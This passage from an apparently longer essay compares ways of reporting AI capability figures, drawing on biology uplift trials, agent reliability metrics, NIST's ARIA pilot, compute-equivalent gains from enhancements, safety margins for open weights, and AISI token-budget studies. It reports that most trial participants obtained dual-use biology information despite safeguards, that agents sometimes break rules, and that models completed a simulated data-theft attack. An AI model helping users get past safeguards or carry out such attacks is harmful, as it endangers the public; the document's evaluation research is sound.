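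Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. ("Dual-use" knowledge can be used to help or to harm.) Novices worked on eight sets of questions and tasks and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts without it.

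The study was small, and its participants were not entirely typical of ordinary users. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 had scientific backgrounds and programming experience, and typically completed one task each. Some participants had already worked on evaluating language models or writing prompts for them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

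Even these participants often scored lower than the models did on their own. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments. Experts averaged 22%, Zhang and colleagues' novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. If those models are newer than the ones the novices had, the gap between the novices and the models exaggerates how much performance is lost when people use a model.

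The two biology studies used models of roughly the same generation, so their results probably differ largely because of the tasks. A person answering a written question can submit the model's answer, but in a laboratory they have to choose the right materials, keep the cells uncontaminated and notice when an instruction is wrong. Joe Torres, a co-author of the laboratory trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

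A single typical-use figure for "biology" would hide this difference, so a profile would need separate figures for laboratory work and for planning or answering questions. Neither study covers models released in 2026, so neither shows how much current models help.

Such trials can still change expert opinion about danger. Some people who saw the laboratory result lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat, according to a post for METR (2026) by a researcher who worked on the trial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future version of the trial found that AI made success five times as likely, the forecasters would associate that with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

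### Measuring how reliably an agent works

A company that lets an agent act without supervision has nobody to catch the agent's mistakes, so it needs to know how frequent, predictable and damaging they are. Rabanser and colleagues measure these things separately from average accuracy, using twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

One measure of how consistent an agent's outcomes are uses p, the share of runs that succeed when the agent attempts a task several times. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it in half the runs.

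The two models in the earlier example of five attempts both have an average success rate of 60%. The first has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its true consistency is (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. The second always solves the same six tasks out of ten, so its true consistency is 1. A company could give the second model those six tasks and leave the other four to its staff, but staff would have to check every result from the first.

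The measured score also depends on the number of runs. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs per task, so few that chance alone often makes an inconsistent agent look consistent. With five runs, the model with a true score of 0.04 would get about 0.23 on average.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy. If an agent solves 80% of tasks normally but 60% when the same requests are worded differently, its robustness to wording is 0.75. The researchers also make tools fail and change the format of the data the agent receives. Scores are capped at 1, even if the agent does better under the changed conditions.

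To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is that it succeeded. The main measure is one minus the average squared difference between its confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 on a task if it succeeded and 0.81 if it failed.

The safety score combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the consequences are. The researchers keep it out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of its tasks, always with the most serious consequences, still has a safety score of 0.99.

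The researchers tested 15 models, released over about two years ending in mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used the 26 tasks whose grading others had verified. Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible gains on GAIA.

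Some parts of reliability improved more than others. Newer models' confidence matched their success rates better, and the most recent leading models broke fewer rules. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still had trouble with reworded requests, which ordinary users are likely to produce.

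These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one scaffold. The scores are also less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues suggest. An agent that solves every task every time has perfect outcome consistency. The main predictability score also rises with accuracy. An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that succeeds 90% of the time and always states 90% scores 0.91, even though both judge their chances correctly. The separate scores are most informative when an agent succeeds on some tasks and fails on others.

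Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on an earlier, 14-model version of the study, asks NIST to treat reliability as an evaluation objective alongside capability. It recommends that evaluators run tasks repeatedly and report how results vary between runs. It also argues that the required level of reliability depends on whether a person checks the work. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but inadequate for working alone. If it handles 1,000 refund requests a day, it gets about 100 wrong, and these errors become wrong payments unless staff check and correct them.

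### Field tests with ordinary tasks

The Princeton tests simulate ordinary conditions but involve no human users. NIST (2025) included human users in a pilot of its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The pilot combined three methods. In model testing, evaluators give an application a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they might in real life.

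The pilot used everyday tasks: learning about a television series without spoilers, planning a meal around dietary restrictions, and planning a trip. Field testers chatted with an application until they felt they had the information they needed. They then answered questions about the experience, including how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Trained annotators also judged the conversations.

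NIST turned these judgements into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. Its example results for validity and reliability look like this:

| Application's task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Planning a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each had a different task. The method that gave the highest risk score varied by application. The television application did worse with ordinary users than with people trying to break it, while the meal planner did worst in model testing, which used fixed prompts. Comparisons within an application are also rough, because the three methods did not use all the same questions and model testing used only three prompts for television, eight for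 meals and five for travel.

The pilot also shows why evaluators can't rely on user satisfaction alone. In the field tests of the meal planner, users' answers gave a risk score of 2.03, compared with 3.56 from the annotators. For the television application, users' answers gave the higher score, 5.00 compared with 3.58. Users know whether an answer met their needs, but may not notice that it is wrong. One participant in the Oxford study justified a medical decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

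### Deciding whose use is typical

No single person represents everyone who uses a model, and the average depends on whom the researchers include. Suppose a model raises specialists' success rate by 20 percentage points and lowers novices' by 5. The average effect is a loss of 2.5 points if 90% of users are novices, but a gain of 7.5 points if half are.

Studies use different populations. Bean and colleagues chose a sample to match the British adult population. In the laboratory trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, although they had little practical experience. Their use of AI varied widely, from almost no tokens to 1.4 million over the eight weeks.

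A profile could report results separately for each group of users, such as patients, nurses and doctors. An employer could then look at the group most like its own staff, and readers could recalculate the average for a different mix of users. Hong and colleagues recommend interpreting evaluations in light of the intended users' expertise.

Reporting separate figures for different groups requires larger samples, however. Hong and colleagues checked whether reasoning ability, prior biology experience or prior experience with AI changed how much the models helped. They found no clear effect, but they could check only the cell-growing task because too few people had completed the others. A trial with 77 people in its AI group could easily miss a difference between subgroups. Evaluators therefore have little evidence yet about which groups need separate figures.

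### Keeping the results up to date

Trials with people also take longer than AI companies usually allow for testing. Bean and colleagues collected their last conversations in October 2024 and published in February 2026, almost 16 months later. In the laboratory trial, participants got access to GPT-5 only partway through and to Claude Opus 4.1 less than a week before the end. According to METR's post, four new frontier models launched during that trial.

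The post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using faster benchmarks in between. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models came out. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, but much of that was preparation. Once researchers have recruited participants, adding another model is straightforward.

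Repeated trials are less useful when a developer can't tighten the safeguards after release, as with published weights. METR's post also excludes cases where the danger between trials would be intolerable.

Replacing human participants with AI would make studies much cheaper to repeat, but Bean and colleagues found that this did not work for their medical scenarios. They had GPT-4o play the patient and consult the same three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Simulated patients and real people also did well at naming conditions in different scenarios.

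How quickly a trial goes out of date depends partly on what limited its participants. If the limit was the model's knowledge, a better model should soon improve their results. If people struggled to ask for help or recognise a good answer, a more knowledgeable model might make less difference. The laboratory trial partly supports the second explanation, because heavier users of AI were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But the models also made errors, especially in choosing DNA sequences and materials. Future models might make fewer of these errors and get better at asking users for missing information. Every typical-use figure should therefore be reported with the date of the study and the product people used.

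### Skilled users whom a trial may miss

Repeating a trial doesn't solve the problem of rare attackers. Their successes barely change an average over a million users, and the trial's sample may not include any of them. If one user in 1,000 has the skill to do something dangerous with a model, a trial of the model with 77 randomly chosen people has only about a 7% chance of including any such person. If only one in 100,000 has that skill, the chance is below 0.1%.

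Supporters of typical-use figures can reply that evaluators should report the spread of results as well as the average. Zhang and colleagues, for example, show separate scores for the best-performing half of participants. The Princeton comment recommends reporting worst-case outcomes and the distribution of failures by severity. These additions help when the important users or failures are common enough to appear in the data, but they can't show what an unusually skilled person would achieve if no such person took part.

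Researchers could deliberately recruit experts, and METR's post urges them to start piloting such trials. According to the post, these trials would probably be substantially harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the task is original research, and dangerous subjects need closer oversight. The trials would also measure expert use rather than typical use.

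METR accepts in its post that trials can't replace all other safety tests. It is not yet clear whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effects in biology. They might underestimate the effects because many participants are slow to learn how to use a model well, and because other companies and researchers may need months to build tools that make the same model more useful.

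## The case for reporting what a model could do after later improvements

People may use a model for years after its release. During that time, the developer may train it further, while users and other companies build better tools around it. Tests by experts and trials with ordinary users both measure what the model can do at the time of the study. Supporters of a future-enhanced figure think a release decision should also consider what the same model will be able to do later.

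### How a correct figure becomes too low

Far more people can improve a leading model than can train one, because improving a trained model costs much less. Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed published techniques for doing so in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). The one-time computing cost was typically less than 1% of the cost of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They estimated that the computing for GPT-4's training cost around $50 million. One per cent of that is $500,000, which many companies could pay, and 0.01% is $5,000, which a keen hobbyist could pay.

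These sums leave out human labour, which can be expensive. One technique needed 800,000 human judgements about single steps in mathematical reasoning, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each. But once somebody has published the result, others can copy it. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and in April the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub was AutoGPT, a program that prompts GPT-4 to divide a goal into tasks and carry them out.

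Some improvements also give a model abilities that its original testers had no way to measure. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. The system could search the web, plan how to synthesize a chemical and send instructions to a liquid-handling robot.

A developer's ability to respond to such improvements depends on who has the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards, restrict features or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights or someone steals them, other people have copies that it can't recall or update. A capability figure that was accurate on release day may be too low within months, and by then the developer can't reverse a decision to publish the weights.

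### Converting improvements into training compute

Davidson and colleagues sort enhancements into five kinds: new tools, better prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Researchers had tested these on different benchmarks, and five extra points may be much harder to gain on one than on another. The paper therefore converts every improvement into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute (the computation used to train the model) to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

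Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and an enhancement raises its score to p*. If an unenhanced model would need compute C′ to reach p*, the gain is C′/C.

For example, suppose ten times as much training compute adds 10 points to a score, while a new scaffold adds 7. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the compute-equivalent gain is 10^(7/10), or about 5. The model with the scaffold performs like a model trained with about five times as much compute.

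Often there was too little data to draw such a line, so Davidson and colleagues could only give a minimum for the gain. In one study, a model with 6 billion parameters, or weights, wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem, and a fine-tuned copy picked the best. This beat a model with 175 billion parameters that took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26.

The paper's estimates include these:

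| Kind of enhancement | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computing cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Getting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
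| Scaffolding | An agent that explores several courses of action and reflects on its failures | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

Most enhancements in the review had a gain above 5, and for some it was above 20. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on papers by each technique's inventors, who may have chosen benchmarks on which it did well. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning also came from models trained on too little data for their size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. When the researchers repeated the calculation with a newer family of models, the gain was only 1.2 to 2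 on seven benchmarks, and an eighth gave no meaningful result.

### What researchers have measured since 2023

These estimates date from December 2023, and most of the models behind them were older. METR (2024) then tested the idea by keeping the underlying model fixed and improving what was built on it. Its 195 tasks included setting up a web server, repairing faulty computers and answering difficult questions. The raw version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time in a simple scaffold. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded 30% of the time. That improvement was about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

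METR then tried to raise the success rate by adding tools, rewriting the prompts and having the model propose eight actions at every step, with a second model picking the best. Success rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two popular scaffolds, one of them AutoGPT, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

The result suggests that once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model to act as an agent, outsiders may find it hard to improve it much further. In METR's 2026 comparison of scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex had no clear advantage over simpler ones, which is consistent with this. But METR could not fully retrain GPT-4 in 2024, and its tasks did not test dangerous abilities. Developers may have done less to improve performance on dangerous tasks, which would leave outsiders more room to improve it. METR expected "substantial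 headroom to remain".

A large improvement followed later in 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, a 2025 study by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the compute-equivalent gain from this change. On a test of PhD-level science questions, o1 did as well as its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have with about nine times the training compute. For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. About half of that gain came from the new training and half from letting the model reason for longer.

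Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which models shared a common base. Still, the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. A forecast based only on the prompts and scaffolds of early 2024 would have missed most of this improvement. Later users can also gain more from reasoning models, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), because they can often improve the models' performance by paying for more inference compute. If computing gets cheaper, an attacker with a fixed budget can get more from the same model without any new techniques.

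A safety decision also needs an estimate of how fast improvements arrive. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a 2024 draft for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, Lifland, Becker and Campos asked how much an old model gains as new techniques appear, with open-weight and stolen models in mind. They roughly estimated that the total compute-equivalent gain grew about tenfold a year, or about 4 to 40 times a year under other assumptions about how well techniques combine. Many of their inputs were guesses, and they asked readers not to take the number too seriously.

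### Acting before the dangerous score

A developer can use a safety margin to allow for future improvements without knowing exactly what they will be. METR's 2024 study explains that the margin has to cover improvements made by the developer before the next round of tests and those made by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they have stolen the weights.

A developer should act once a model's score reaches D − g(h + r), where D is the score it considers dangerous, g is the most it expects later work to add to the score each month, h is the number of months until the next test, and r is the number of months it needs to strengthen protections after a bad result.

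Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 and later work could add 1 point a month. If the developer tests every three months and needs one month to respond, it needs a margin of 4 points and should act at 56. If it tests every six months, it needs a margin of 7 points and should act at 53. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer act on a later test, so if it wants its decision to hold for two years, it needs a margin of 24 points and should not publish a model that scores above 36.

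The value of g should be near the top of the plausible range, because actual gains would exceed a middle estimate about half the time. The formula assumes that testers have already found the model's current maximum. If they may have missed it, they need a further allowance for the elicitation gap.

Davidson and colleagues suggest creating a margin by lowering the success rate at which a task counts as passed, or the number of tasks a model must pass before testers say it has an ability. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts. The paper adds that a developer may need less margin if it monitors how customers use the model and can stop a risky enhancement, for instance by limiting access. This works only while the model runs on servers the developer controls.

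A wide margin makes developers pay for strong protections around models that may never need them, or keep useful models from the public. METR (2024) designed its example protocol to avoid being overly conservative for the threats it covers. Developers can narrow the margin by testing more often. In the example above, testing every three months instead of every six lets a developer release models that score up to 3 points higher without the extra protections.

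### A margin on training compute

Regulators can apply the same reasoning before anyone has tested a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer "of an order of magnitude or so" to such thresholds to allow for better enhancements in future. A regulator that thought models became worrying at 10^26 operations with today's techniques would then set the threshold at 10^25.

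Counting the compute spent on enhancements would not show how much they improve a model. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as the main training run, so including it barely changes the total, even if fine-tuning improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler also consider this counting impractical because many companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model.

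By Lifland and colleagues' central estimate, a tenfold margin would cover about one year of improvements. It would last about 20 months at their lower growth rate and about seven and a half months at their higher one. The margin would also bring many more models under the rule. Training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. At that rate, a threshold ten times lower would apply to leading models about 20 months earlier.

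Heim and Koessler would accept some excess caution because they want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, and its developer could drop precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. A wide margin is easier to defend for a rule that triggers testing than for one that forbids release.

### Counting abilities that nobody has yet

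Critics can object that a future-enhanced figure credits a model with abilities nobody has seen. If a developer restricts the model because of that figure, users lose something useful today because of a danger that may never appear. METR's work on GPT-4 found no large gain from a few months of better scaffolding, so a forecast that assumed one would have been too high.

Supporters can answer that this objection has less force when a developer cannot restrict a model after releasing it. A company that hosts its own model can watch for improvements and tighten access later, but one that publishes the weights has to forecast improvements before release, even if its forecast is that there will be none. This answer holds only if such forecasts are at least roughly right, and how accurate they have been is a separate question.

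A developer can replace part of the forecast with a test by making some of the improvements that attackers might make. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible in dangerous fields. Others could still achieve more. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which reports the work, acknowledges that the training data were limited in size and variety, and cites research in which scaffolds that let an agent delegate tasks to other agents improved performance. Because testers could measure the effect of the fine-tuning they tried, they only had to predict the effect of the improvements they left out.

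The profile should also report the future-enhanced figure next to the measured maximum and label each. A reader who sees "40% now, 45% to 60% expected within a year" can disagree with the forecast and still use the measurement, which a single figure of 60% would not allow.

### How far ahead to look

If a profile counts later improvements without setting an end date, a cautious evaluator would have to treat almost any model as dangerous, because nobody can rule out every technique that people might invent over the next fifty years.

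A model's original training probably limits what later work can add. Lifland and colleagues think it would be practically impossible to enhance GPT-2, a model from 2019, until it matched GPT-4 at competitive programming. Heim and Koessler expect enhancements to keep adding to models' abilities, but not to let a model "leapfrog" others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) provides some newer evidence for this view by comparing models by the compute used in their main training run. The best scores rose with compute much more consistently among models that developers had trained further than among models with no further training, where those with more compute sometimes scored lower. This is evidence that the main training run still matters, but it doesn't show where the limit for a particular model lies.

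Setting a fixed forecast period addresses the problem more directly. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it concluded from an aggressive extrapolation over the next six months that further development would pose low risk for the threats it considered, though it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. The forecast covered OpenAI's continued development, which could include new models, but a profile can include the same kind of forecast for one model and its enhancements.

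Looking six months ahead may suit a model that its developer will retest by then, but published weights have no such natural date. One option is to look ahead to when a clearly better model is likely to be freely available, since an attacker would then have little reason to use the old one. This makes the decision depend on *marginal risk*, the danger that a release adds to what is already available. OpenAI judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, partly because of what existing open-weight models could do.

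The weakness of comparing a model with those already public is that every developer can do it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* warns that a series of releases that each add only a little could together bring dangerous abilities within everyone's reach. The comparison therefore can't replace a check against a fixed level of danger.

### Why one multiplier misleads

Compute-equivalent gains differ greatly between tasks, so a single margin, such as treating every model as if it had ten times its training compute, would not be accurate for every task. Davidson and colleagues credit one model with a gain of over 20 on facts and mathematics, but the same model showed no significant improvement at translation, even with a translation tool. Epoch AI found that reasoning models did no better than their predecessors on about 10% of the benchmarks it examined, including one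 on guessing where a photograph was taken.

Compute-equivalent gain can also overstate an improvement. In the earlier example, a scaffold added 7 points and tenfold compute added 10. If tenfold compute had added only 1 point, the same scaffold would have a compute-equivalent gain of 10^7, or ten million. The scaffold would be no better than before, and the number would be huge only because extra training compute hardly helps with that task. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of techniques on a mathematics benchmark and 12 for the same combination on a science benchmark. They regarded some of these estimates as implausibly high.

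An evaluator also can't simply multiply the gains from different techniques. Lifland and colleagues put the gain from including solved examples in a prompt at 26 and the gain from step-by-step reasoning at 3. Multiplying them gives 78, but they guessed that the combined gain was only about 45 because the two techniques overlap. In another case, the combined gain from two scaffolding methods seemed to be almost the full product of their separate gains. Researchers had published too few tests of combinations to say which result is typical.

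Lifland and colleagues recommended that future work concentrate on trends in raw performance. Under this approach, a capability profile would include a separate forecast for each domain, in points on the test it already uses. The cybersecurity forecast, for example, would be based on repeated attempts to improve models at cybersecurity tasks. The compute-equivalent gain remains useful for thresholds set in compute, where a regulator has no test score to adjust.

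### Naming an actor and an expiry date

A future-enhanced figure, like a maximal one, should name an actor, because a date alone doesn't specify who will make the improvements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a company's policy of preparing the version it tests to reflect the current tools and scaffolds that "a particular threat actor" might use. A future-enhanced figure would extend this approach to the tools that actor is likely to have by the stated date.

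A profile might then report that a small criminal group with $50,000 and access to the public service is expected to reach 45% to 60% on a given cybersecurity test by June 2027, compared with a measured 40% today. This forecast is narrow enough that later testers can check it by giving the same model the tools available in June 2027 and seeing whether its score falls within the range.

The entry should also carry an expiry date, after which readers should stop relying on it and the developer should retest the model. It should expire sooner if, for example, the weights are stolen or someone discovers a new training method. The company policy quoted above also mentions that AI systems that automate AI research could increase the potential for enhancements. A trend measured when people did most of that research might then underestimate how quickly models improve.

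## How far apart the three figures are

The choice between the three figures would matter little if they were usually within a few points of each other, but researchers have seldom measured all three for the same model and task. Most keep the model fixed and change only one thing, either the token budget, the scaffold, or the reasoning setting (how much the model reasons before it acts). These changes have moved some scores by less than one percentage point and one score by 80 points. A higher score from a stronger test setup doesn't by itself show how well the model performs for ordinary users.

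### Raising the token budget

The broadest measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. They also included earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models.

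On the five main benchmarks, every model ran in the same simple scaffold, and the researchers changed the usual procedure in three ways. They raised the budget to between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt. They had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, so it could keep going. They also let it submit up to 999 answers, although a second model ended the attempt if several answers in a row meant the same thing. The model received a score for each answer in half the attempts and only an acknowledgement in the other half.

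The table gives the average gain between the usual budget and the largest one tested. Its last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
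| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small because the researchers started from the top of the usual range and added only about a third more tokens. All six models were still improving when they reached the token limit. On HealthBench, by contrast, a token budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference.

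The two largest gains are uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues report uncertainties of plus or minus 11.0 points for FrontierMath and 10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam, almost as large as the gains themselves. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

*More compute, more capability*, AISI's July 2026 account of this work, gives figures that look much larger. It reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam up to 5 million. AISI doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative increases.

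The 22% is almost certainly a relative increase, because McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 11.9 percentage points over the wider range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. Their models averaged 41.7% at 5 million tokens, so a 22% relative increase to that level would be a gain of 7.5 points, from 34.2%.

The published averages don't show whether the 25% is a relative rise or a rise of 25 percentage points. The models scored about 66% on the software benchmarks at the largest budgets, so a relative rise of 25% would be about 13 points. Either reading is compatible with the small software gains in the table, because AISI's figure measures the rise from 1 million tokens and the table starts from 7.3 million or 16 million.

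### Attacks that need tens of millions of tokens

In cybersecurity, larger token budgets also let models solve tasks they had never solved before. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with Irregular, describes tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models could not solve those tasks.

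With the larger budget of up to 50 million tokens, an attempt cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. A criminal could afford that, so a maximal figure based on 10 million tokens would understate what most attackers with access to the model could achieve. The cost is a greater burden for evaluators, who have to repeat many tasks several times.

The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks), takes even more tokens to complete. The model has to carry out 32 steps to steal data from a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI, no model it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. The task is still easier than a real attack, because the network is small and has no defenders, and the model starts with access to it.

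AISI found that the success rate on its cyber tasks rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In its example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each of roughly 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the first 5.4 points take only 2 million more tokens, but gaining another 5.4 points after 50 million takes 50 million more. A score measured with a small budget can therefore be far too low.

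### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks

AI agents use more tokens on tasks that take people longer. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to succeed, across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relation was a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, where 1 would mean that tokens are proportional to time. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour.

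Suppose an agent needs 300,000 tokens for a ten-minute task, 1.8 million for a one-hour task and 18 million for a ten-hour task. With a limit of 2.5 million, it can finish the two shorter tasks but runs out of tokens about a seventh of the way through the ten-hour task. It fails that task however skilled it is, so its score makes it look incapable of long tasks even though the tester's limit caused the failure.

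The token budget affects time horizons, which AISI measures at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

With 20 times as many tokens, the measured horizons grew only six- or sevenfold. Long tasks may need disproportionately many tokens, or models may fail some of them for reasons that a larger budget can't fix. The 14-hour estimate is also uncertain. In May 2026, the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate goes beyond the length of any task it tested.

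### Why newer models gain more

A larger budget helps only if the model can keep making progress. According to AISI, many models before late 2025 soon lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes or planned badly over long periods, so more tokens mostly added cost.

A small reduction in the rate of fatal mistakes can have a large effect on long tasks. Suppose an older model has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake in every million tokens of work, and a newer one has a 1% chance. On a task that needs 2.5 million tokens, the older model succeeds about 77% of the time and the newer one about 98%. On a task that needs 50 million, they succeed about 0.5% and 61% of the time. A test with a low token limit would make the two models look fairly similar and miss the tasks on which they differ most.

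To find the source of the improvement, McFadyen and colleagues measured reach, reliability and efficiency separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts, reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which included AISI's short cyber tasks, and were more reliable on five and more efficient on four. They therefore improved mainly by solving more tasks, and solving them more consistently, rather than by using fewer tokens.

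Newer models clearly gained more than older ones from each tenfold increase in tokens on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cyber tasks, once they had begun to succeed. This difference was weak or absent on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. AISI also notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the test suite.

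### Where more tokens help little

HealthBench is the clearest case of a plateau, since all six models stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit. A model answering a medical question has no comparable check. But McFadyen and colleagues say their scaffold may have suited the benchmark badly, or the model marking the answers may have failed to recognise better ones.

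The score also depends on how a tester divides the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On HealthBench, where success meant scoring above the median, the success rate rose from 50.1% with one attempt to 78.4% with ten. On Humanity's Last Exam it rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. The gains on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro were only 2.8 points each, and some of the newest models did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt. A model that has stopped improving with longer attempts may therefore still score higher with several shorter ones.

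Even agents that keep improving do so more slowly as the budget grows. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and rated the quality of their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. An agent that makes ten times as many independent attempts and keeps the best one gains exactly 400 points. If one agent makes 100 attempts and an identical agent makes ten, each of the 110 is equally likely to be the best, so the odds favour the first agent by ten to one.

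The agents in the study improved throughout the range, but their rate of improvement peaked and then fell. Eventually, they improved no faster by continuing one long run than by starting afresh.

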